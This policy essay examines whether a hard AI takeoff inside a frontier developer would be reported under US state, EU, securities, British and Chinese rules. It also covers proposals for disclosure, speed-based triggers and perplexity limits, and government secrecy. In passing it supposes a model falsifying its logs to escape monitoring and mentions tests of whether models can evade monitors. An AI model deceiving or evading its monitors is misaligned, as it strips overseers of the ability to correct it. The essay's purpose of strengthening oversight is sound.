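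A tripling of research speed could easily matter to investors. For uncertain events, American courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so even a 10% chance of doubling a company's value would probably count as important. But a company doesn't have to publish every important fact immediately. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that are misleading because of what the company left out.

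In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports that left its old risk warnings unchanged and didn't mention the flaw. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue, because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it already has. A company that wrote that AI "could" transform its research when AI already had would run the same risk, though it could reduce that risk by writing as little as possible on the subject.

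The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Investors can sue over an important omission from its registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. This helps explain why Anthropic's clearest warning about acceleration appeared in its S-1. A private company that isn't planning a public offering files no such reports and can brief its investors in confidence, as long as it doesn't defraud them.

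A listed company can also brief officials without telling the market. The rule against giving important news to selected people covers disclosures to investors and market professionals, not to governments. Under securities law, the public could therefore learn of a takeoff from a quarterly report before any AI regulator does, or US officials could know about it for months before shareholders do.

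### Britain and China

Britain has no law that makes frontier developers report on their models. The government promised in 2024 to place requirements on the companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by early 2026. The AI Security Institute still relies on companies to provide their models voluntarily. Data protection law requires companies to report many leaks of personal data within 72 hours, but faster research alone would not trigger that duty. The lack of a reporting law affects domestic as well as foreign companies, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

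China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register services that can influence public opinion and submit them to a security assessment. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but this duty doesn't cover successful experiments. The state may have less need to require reports, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work when asked. Officials would still have to know what to ask, though those with close ties to a company might well hear of a breakthrough informally.

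### A threefold speed-up in ten weeks

Suppose an American developer with revenue above $500 million starts using a new internal model on January 4, 2027. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and staff in California and New York use it. By March 15, the company's research is going three times as fast as before. Nobody is hurt, the model deceives nobody, and the company releases nothing.

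The company doesn't have to file an incident report anywhere. Neither state requires a public transparency report for a model used only inside the company, because both define deployment as giving a model to a third party. Lending the model to an outside evaluator such as METR wouldn't count as deployment either.

The clauses on internal use might lead the company to report the speed-up. If the company's framework treats faster research as a source of catastrophic risk, the company should assess the speed-up and summarise the assessment for both states. New York's summary would be due by April 30, 116 days after the speed-up began. California's would arrive on a schedule the company sets, perhaps around the same time. If the framework doesn't cover research speed, both summaries could discuss bioweapons and cyberattacks but omit the speed-up.

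If the company's speed rose steadily to three times the old rate and then stayed there, by April 30 it would have made about 40 weeks of progress in under 17 weeks. The delay would have been slightly longer if the speed-up had begun on the first day of a longer quarter.

| Regime | Nearest clause | Does it produce a report? | When, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summary of internal-use risk | Only if the company's assessment covers research speed | About every three months, in confidence, to the Office of Emergency Services |
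| New York | Summary of internal-use risk | Only if the company's assessment covers research speed | By April 30, in confidence, to the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Notice of a large model | Only if the act covers internal use, and then without the research speed | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, to the Commission |
| Federal AI policy | None | No | An official would have to ask |
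| US securities law, if the company is listed | Quarterly report on known trends | Possibly, if the effect on the business is material | By May 10, to the public |
| Britain | None | No | The company could volunteer it |
| China, for a similar Chinese company | None | No | The state could ask |

An Illinois auditor might find the acceleration later, if the auditor looked for it. The other document that could reach the public is a revised version of the company's framework. If the company had promised to pause at twice the old speed and in February raised the limit to five times, both states would require it to publish the new version within 30 days, and readers could guess why it had changed.

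The law would require much faster reporting if, say, staff discovered on March 1 that the model had been falsifying its logs to escape monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would have to report to New York by March 4 and to California by March 16. Those reports would be about the deception, and the company could leave out how fast its research was going.

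## What should companies report, to whom and how fast?

Most proposals would have a frontier developer publish a summary of its internal AI use every few months, give regulators the details in confidence, and report serious incidents within days. A company could follow such rules during a hard takeoff and still leave outsiders unaware of it for months, because a takeoff need not cause an incident. Better rules would also require a company to report when its progress is fast, and to give the main figures to the public as well as to officials.

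### What should a report contain?

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of what companies should disclose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The list has four categories and covers any model that a company uses for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. For now, they let companies decide exactly which disclosures should be public and which confidential, but their discussion suggests roughly the split below.

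| Category | Example questions | For the public | In confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research? What share of internal computing do they use? | Test scores, broad differences from public models | Detailed computing figures, and for a short time which model family each one belongs to |
| Usage | What do the models work on, and how long do they run without a person steering them? | Kinds of task | Which parts of the training process they touch, and with how much autonomy |
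| Safety mitigations | What monitors the models, and has the company tried to fool the monitors? | Alignment methods, a general account of safeguards | Specific monitors and their weaknesses |
| Governance | What may the models not do, and who can use them? | Policies and procedures for raising concerns | Which employees have access, details of audits |

Companies that find the whole list too much could start by reporting four items: which worrying behaviours they watch for and what they would do about them, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards they have, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A takeoff should affect at least the second and fourth, since the gap between internal and public models would widen and human experts would probably review a shrinking share of the changes.

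The list doesn't include how fast capability is growing, so readers would have to work that out by comparing successive reports. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, calls for companies to publish how quickly their models are improving and what is driving the improvement. It also calls for information on how research staffing is changing and how computing is divided between experiments designed by AI and by people.

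But they would leave all of this voluntary. They want legal duties only for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. For a takeoff, a legal duty to report pace seems more important than these. A company that publishes its pace voluntarily can stop at any time, and it would have the most reason to stop when the figures became alarming. OpenAI has the stronger position because it wants a law requiring companies to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of the research loop they have automated.

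### How often?

Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its internal models changes significantly. They admit that "significant" still needs a definition. One definition they discuss is any change that undermines the company's published safety case, which is its argument that the system is safe enough to use.

Anthropic's own framework for federal law, published in June 2026, sets longer deadlines. It would require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Amodei added that companies should assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Assessments at these points would suit a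 software explosion better than a fixed schedule does, because each cycle involves training a model and putting it to work.

| Proposal | Regular report | Urgent report | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Every 90 days | After a significant change in internal use | The public in summary, regulators and auditors in detail |
| Fist and colleagues | Voluntary, with no fixed schedule | Incidents, under federal law | Mainly the public, with incident reports going to the government |
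| Anthropic's June framework | Every six months | Serious incidents, within 15 days | The public, with incident reports going to a federal agency |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced in July 2026) | Periodic summaries of risk from internal use | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | The Commerce Department |

A company progressing at ten times its old pace would make a month of normal progress in 72 hours and five months' worth in 15 days. A reporting interval that shrinks as progress speeds up would therefore work better than a fixed one. To keep outsiders no more than three months' worth of normal progress behind, a company would have to report every 47 days at 1.9 times its old pace, which is Anthropic's present rate, and every nine days at ten times.

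The reporting interval matters only if the rule covers the most capable models. On December 4 Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Some of these models may still be covered, because California's law adds later training to the total. Even so, the threshold already seems to miss some of the most capable models in the world. A rule meant to detect a takeoff should apply to a company's most capable model, however much computation was used to train it.

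### Reporting when nobody is hurt

Harm usually triggers incident reporting, but a takeoff might harm nobody for months. People in aviation and nuclear power have learned to report events in which nobody was hurt.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's pilots.

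The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots didn't trust it because the agency could also punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no accident or crime. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

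Pilots report safety problems because reporting is easy and protects them, and because the recipient has no power over their careers. Employees of AI companies could have a similar system. A researcher who would never write to an attorney general might still tell a neutral technical body that the models had started choosing their own experiments.

The anonymity would be weaker, though. A report about an unnamed airliner could come from any of thousands of crews, but perhaps only three companies could have written a report about an unnamed AI that had tripled the speed of research. Airlines also gain little by hiding near misses from one another, since a crash hurts the whole industry, whereas a company in a takeoff would be reporting its greatest success rather than a mistake, and would prefer that its rivals didn't know. Near misses also happen often enough for analysts to find patterns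 in them, while a hard takeoff might happen only once.

The International Nuclear Event Scale, introduced in 1990, rates events from 0 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Ratings depend on harm to people, releases of radiation, and how many safeguards failed. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The event was rated 3 even though no radiation escaped.

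The same idea could apply to AI research. If people reviewed 80% of the changes to a company's training process in January and 5% in March, the company would have lost a safeguard even if every change was harmless. Charnock and colleagues already ask for the share of changes that people review, so a law could require a company to report when that share fell below a set level.

However, nuclear engineers know much more about their safeguards than AI companies know about theirs. Engineers can say how thick a reactor's lid should be, but nobody knows how much human review is enough when research is going ten times faster. Even nuclear ratings can be slow to reflect how bad an accident is. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 11, 2011 at 4, then at 5, and raised the rating to 7 only on April 12.

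A bill in Congress comes closer to treating a takeoff as reportable in itself. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on an internal model that had shown, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Fist and colleagues think the bill would be effective, but a company could argue that its models had never sped up research unprompted, since automated researchers normally work on instructions. Companies could also dispute what "materially" means unless somebody set a numerical threshold.

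### A trigger based on speed

Suppose a law required a company to report after its acceleration factor had stayed at 2 or more for three months. Assume the old pace was 15 points a year on an index like Epoch's, as it was at Anthropic before October 2025, and that someone tests the company's best internal model every month.

This rule would cause many false alarms because the scores are noisy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so a typical error is around 2 points. The slope of a line through four monthly scores is therefore uncertain by about 11 points a year, or 0.7 in the acceleration factor. A company whose pace hadn't changed would seem to have doubled it about 8% of the time. If regulators checked five such companies every quarter, they would have roughly an 80% chance of at least one false alarm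 a year. Waiting six months instead of three would cut that yearly chance to less than 1%, but delay every real alarm by three months.

Delay is the more serious problem in a hard takeoff. A company whose pace jumped tenfold would make 30 months of normal progress in the three months before it had to report. It could also avoid reporting altogether by slowing down for a couple of weeks each quarter, which would restart the waiting period.

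A rule could instead count how far ahead of its old trend the company has got:

lead over old trend = (acceleration factor − 1) × time

The company would have to report when this lead reached three months. Any lead gained before a short pause would still count toward the three months.

| True acceleration factor | Report if the factor stays at 2 or more for three months | Report when the lead reaches three months |
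|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Never | After 6 months |
| 2 | After 3 months | After 3 months |
| 4 | After 3 months | After 1 month |
| 10 | After 3 months | After 10 days |

On the assumed index, a three-month lead is 3.75 points. A single test would show a lead that large by chance about 3% of the time, which is too often. If a second, independent test had to agree, the chance would fall to about 0.1%, and testing five companies monthly would produce a false alarm roughly once in twenty years. Real errors would be less independent, since two tests of one model might share flaws. Ten days' warning would also require testing far more often than once a month.

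Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how this rule would have worked. According to Anthropic's figures, the model scored 5.8 points above the company's old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. The company would have had to report in April, seven months before METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old trend, and many people would have wrongly decided that April's alarm was false.

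Progress can also speed up enough to set off an alarm without AI improving itself. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when companies started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete, showed a speed-up of only 40%, starting that October. An alarm set to go off at 1.5 times the earlier rate of progress would have gone off on Epoch's measure but not on METR's. The acceleration Epoch found came from a new way of training models, and no takeoff followed. The first report should therefore prompt a closer look, but nobody should assume from it that AI has begun improving itself.

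A company could game a speed trigger by choosing the period against which its pace is measured. If the rule compared each year with the year before, a company that doubled its pace every year would always report a factor of 2, even though after three years it would be moving eight times as fast. The law would have to fix the reference period in advance. A company could also submit a weaker model for testing, or choose a test on which its models already scored close to the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best scores on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4, but only to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model could honestly score much higher, and an index that relied on MMLU would have shown progress slowing to a halt.

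It also matters who does the measuring. Fist and colleagues note that in August 2026 Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models setting a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up. The trigger would need to be based on tests of the company's internal models, run by somebody outside the company.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure they thought every company could use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to a model it had not released.

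A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of its average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

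OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could set off a rapid series of improvements in this stage of training as soon as 2027. He wants companies to agree not to go past a certain level until they can monitor and understand their models better.

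On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and said it should be used alongside other evaluations. The proposal didn't specify what milestone companies would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would check, as Reuters pointed out in a report cited by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*.

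Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thanked Pachocki for the data and published Anthropic's own curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. He used OpenAI's own models to show this, as reported by the Chinese site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

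| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss barely changed. At Anthropic's old pace, that gain would have taken almost a year and a half. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

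A speed trigger based on loss would therefore not have gone off during one of the largest recent jumps in capability, and it would have exaggerated what came next. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3, and by about 0.14 from o3 to the model that did the mathematics. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one gives an acceleration factor well above 10, mostly because the earlier rate was close to zero. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and less to automation.

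Companies can also game perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it satisfies any limit. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it would sometimes be unclear whether a change in training counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

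They also warn that a company under a limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Even without a limit, reports based on measurements of trained models would miss improvements that a company has found but not yet used, so a takeoff could begin with several months of flat figures and then a sudden leap.

According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan would combine a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants embedded auditors to check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. This approach is a better basis for detecting a takeoff than loss alone. Companies should still publish loss, because it reflects something about the underlying model that a capability score can't, and the two companies already track it.

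The exchange was also useful in itself, because Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model was clearly stronger than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, and the public heard of it within about five weeks. Outsiders can compare only the shapes of different companies' loss curves, though, because each company records loss on its own data.

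### The case for keeping quiet

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against full openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that sharing AI research would mostly benefit society in the short run. In the long run, sharing code, science and possibly information about capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety, but one with a rival a week behind may feel unable to take any precaution that causes delay. Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was more clearly good.

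*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models teams that compete to build powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners would win the race. If it doesn't know where it stands, it has less reason to take the risk.

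If one company announced that its research was going five times faster, the others might drop whatever safety work was slowing them down, which is a serious argument against publishing acceleration factors. Charnock and colleagues have a similar worry about computing, and suggest that companies give the figures only to regulators or trusted third parties if publishing them might make rivals race harder.

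But companies' ignorance of what their rivals are doing also causes problems. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman say the company lost real ground by pausing, and that companies keep having to make such decisions without knowing whether their rivals follow comparable standards. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't make agreements or check one another's precautions. Real companies might be able to do both, but they would need shared figures. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's openness can encourage another's.

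Reporting could also help rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods, read researchers' blog posts and, in some cases, may steal secrets. So information that leaves American companies saves their Chinese competitors about seven months.

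Overall figures on speed would help rivals far less than a breakdown of the causes, as with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Fist and colleagues want much of that breakdown published too, arguing that the leading companies in both countries already understand the general science. They would exempt cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack, but in a takeoff these would make up a growing share of what the company knew.

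To protect trade secrets and prevent theft, a company might reasonably ask for a few days to tighten its security before it announces that a model is improving quickly. It has a weaker case for months of silence if, as Kokotajlo expects, foreign spies would find out anyway.

The last objection is that false alarms could do harm. Announcing a possible takeoff could cause panic, and people would stop listening after two or three mistakes. Companies could also raise false alarms on purpose. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and investors might well pay more for a company whose AI was improving itself. A rule that assumed companies would only understate their progress would be easy to exploit.

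### Different audiences, different details

Companies could answer many of these objections with tiered disclosure, giving some audiences more detail than others. The public could get the acceleration factor with its margin of error, the date and score of the best internal model, and the share of changes to the training process that people still review. Regulators would also learn what caused the speed-up and how the company divides its computing power. Auditors would see the raw data and the methods so they could check everything else.

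A company could first report a warning that might be a false alarm to auditors and regulators. If an independent test confirmed the warning, or if nobody had resolved the matter within, say, ten days, the figures would automatically become public. Without a deadline, bad news could stay confidential indefinitely.

Tiered reporting also depends on who decides what belongs in each tier. Charnock and colleagues leave this to the companies until the risks of publication are clearer, and companies are reluctant to give up that control. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic had the right to remove any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the agreement would have allowed it to withhold a less favorable review. The law should require companies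 to publish the basic figures on speed, so that no company can negotiate an exemption.

A true summary can still mislead, as Anthropic's public statement about its research speed did in August, so a report should give the number and its range.

Reports are also hard to verify without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. That is reasonable in ordinary times, but in a takeoff, a company's leaders might expect to be far more powerful by the time anyone could sue them, and a fine of a few million dollars would hardly matter.

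Charnock and colleagues cite METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. If a company had to report its acceleration factor only when it had calculated one, it could avoid awkward reports by no longer calculating it. Companies should therefore be required to let someone run the tests on schedule, whether or not they want the results.

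Officials also have to understand what they receive. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and the power to place its staff inside frontier developers. The Institute for Progress has separately recommended a staff of 184. Without staff who can understand it, a confidential notice of a tenfold speed-up might get no more attention than OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, which sat in an inbox until the next afternoon.

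Confidential reports would also give their readers information that could move a company's share price. If Anthropic told fifty officials that its research had tripled in speed, some might trade on the news or tell others. Publishing the headline figure at the same time would remove most of the temptation.

Most of these schemes do not include foreign governments. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Later that year, countries adopted a convention that requires them to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. No similar treaty covers AI research, and a software intelligence explosion would not emit anything that a neighbouring country could measure.

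## Would a government that knew tell the public, and could it act?

The US government would probably not tell the public about a takeoff for weeks or months after learning of it. In 2026 it has kept even its rules for testing new AI models secret. It has shown that it can force a company to take models offline at short notice, but it has few people who could judge whether a takeoff was under way and no agreed plan for responding to one.

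### Who would read the report?

The notices that state laws require go first to offices that specialize in other areas. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says state governments generally can't process detailed technical reports securely or make much use of them. California may pass an incident report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to.

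In Washington, the obvious reader is the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Donors promised METR about seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million and 184 staff for the centre. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

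The centre has problems besides money. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and his successor left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. If the White House applies the same test to other candidates, the centre will struggle to hire anyone who has seen automated AI research inside an AI company.

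The centre has reported about 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. But it can't require a company to hand over a model, and a single test measures what a model can do rather than how fast it is improving.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money, and British governments have made hiring researchers from frontier developers one of its main targets. It could recognise a takeoff if a company gave it access, but it couldn't stop one in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models itself, and order a provider to withdraw one from the European market. But an American company could comply with a withdrawal order and keep using the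 model on its own computers in the United States. Winter and Bullock add that the EU is struggling to hire experts, partly because of slow procedures and political pressure to balance nationalities.

### Spies and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's June order gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government systems. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask about a model still under development. But the order invites companies to give early access for up to 30 days, just before a planned release to outside partners.

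A model that tripled the pace of research would probably also be better at hacking, so the NSA might notice a change, but it would be measuring hacking ability and not the pace of research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps, including companies that decline to take part and reviews too short to find the risks.

American law makes it much easier for the NSA and the CIA to spy on companies in China than on companies in the United States, so they may be better placed to detect a Chinese takeoff than an American one. In the United States, they would depend largely on what companies chose to share. The Institute for Progress wants the agencies to collect more from Chinese AI executives, researchers and computer systems, and to warn leaders when Chinese development poses an imminent risk.

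On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

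On paper, this is the American body best placed to respond to a takeoff. Its leaders control intelligence collection and a regulator that can compel testimony, and they have direct access to the President. But Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, and he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). An official who believes that could welcome a takeoff at an American company and want to protect it.

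| Body | What it could learn | What it could do | What the public would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Test results for models that companies volunteer | Advise | Little, since it has stopped publishing assessments |
| NSA | Hacking ability of volunteered models, and foreign intelligence | Classify models, warn the President | Almost nothing |
| Super Intelligence Force | Whatever its leaders' agencies know | Coordinate agencies, advise the President | Whatever the White House chose to release |
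| UK AI Security Institute | Test results for models that companies volunteer | Advise, publish | Often a good deal |
| EU AI Office | Documents and tests for models on the European market | Fine a company, withdraw a model from Europe | Some summaries |

### How long each step takes

Suppose a company sends the government an honest notice that its research is going ten times faster. Officials have to read the notice, understand it, check it, brief someone with authority and get a decision. Recent examples give a rough idea of how long steps like these take.

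| Step | Example | Time | Normal progress made meanwhile at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches the head of government's office | OpenAI's email about Medicare | 9 days | 3 months |
| Officials test the model | Access period in the June order | Up to 30 days | 10 months |
| Agencies design a process | Deadline in the June order | 60 days | 20 months |
| A task force reports on risks and options | Super Intelligence Force | 120 days | 39 months |

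Governments can move faster in an emergency. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days this summer. The order required no new law. But officials already knew what those models could do, and closing a product to customers doesn't necessarily stop a company from using it for research. An export order might restrict that research too, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can count as an export, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers.

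The President could also try to seize a company. In April 1952 Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no power to do so. At ten times the old pace, an AI company would make a year and a half of normal progress in those 55 days, so a ruling against a seizure could come too late to undo its effects.

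Officials may find it harder to know what to order than to have the power to order it. According to the Institute for Progress, the government and the companies have not agreed on any guidelines for an explosion in capability. It wants CAISSI to draft some now that set out which risks are unacceptable, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how a company would move researchers and chips to safety work. Officials would not have to follow the guidelines exactly, since much of the benefit would come from thinking about the problem beforehand. They would also need to know who was in charge, and in June several agencies were still arguing over who should test models.

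### Would a state notice and take over?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, because so much military power would be at stake. A strong state might also try to acquire a foreign project through theft, bribery, threats or force, or destroy it if that failed.

Bostrom's argument depends on a government noticing the project first, though people sometimes cite it as a prediction that a private takeoff can't happen. In 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking, but he expected them to start once respected scientists commonly believed that superintelligence was near. He thought following the few best-funded projects would then be fairly easy. However, a secret project could pose as ordinary software development, bureaucracies might be too rigid to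 see what a breakthrough meant, and the subject could become so politically charged that officials avoided it. Bostrom also thought a total intelligence failure was possible, and that leaders might ignore a correct warning.

He was right that agencies would start to watch. Watching is also easier than he expected in one respect. He wrote that AI research needs only a personal computer, but leading models now need data centres costing billions of dollars, so a takeoff could happen at only a handful of well-known companies.

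Some of the obstacles he listed have also appeared. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), but within weeks he put the head of American intelligence in charge of the subject. Burns's dismissal suggests that political quarrels can outweigh expertise.

So far the United States has not nationalised any AI company, even though more than a thousand employees have warned that automated research may be close. Instead, the companies signed a voluntary accord in late September that commits them to work with independent auditors. This is only weak evidence against Bostrom's prediction, which was about what governments would do once they believed a takeoff was near, because it isn't clear that the US government believes this.

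### When the state keeps the secret

A government that learned of a takeoff could simply join the company in hiding it. The past year gives some idea of how the present administration would behave:

- In May the Commerce Department deleted its web page about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).
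- In June officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
- By early August the White House had finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
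- On October 30 officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found about the framework, including its seven-page text, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

The refusal came 84 days after the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act. By then the group had sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Some of the material may be properly classified, but a White House spokesperson also defended withholding material that isn't. The spokesperson said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

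An administration that won't publish seven pages of rules seems unlikely to volunteer an alarming test result, though the result might still leak. A newspaper learned of the instruction to stop publishing within about a week of the June executive order, apparently because officials were fighting over who should control testing. But people who leak classified test results risk prison, so the public would probably learn less about a takeoff from such fights.

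American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they usually couldn't classify a company's own graph of its research speed, even if it was alarming. But the government could classify its own tests of the company's models, or hire the company and classify the work. It could also give senior staff security clearances, after which they could go to prison for repeating what officials had told them.

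A chief executive could tell the President about a takeoff privately, and the President could offer protection from regulators and rivals in return for silence and early use of the technology. Such a deal might leave no document for anyone to request. De Mooy describes the summer's reviews as similarly informal, with no published criteria, and thinks companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

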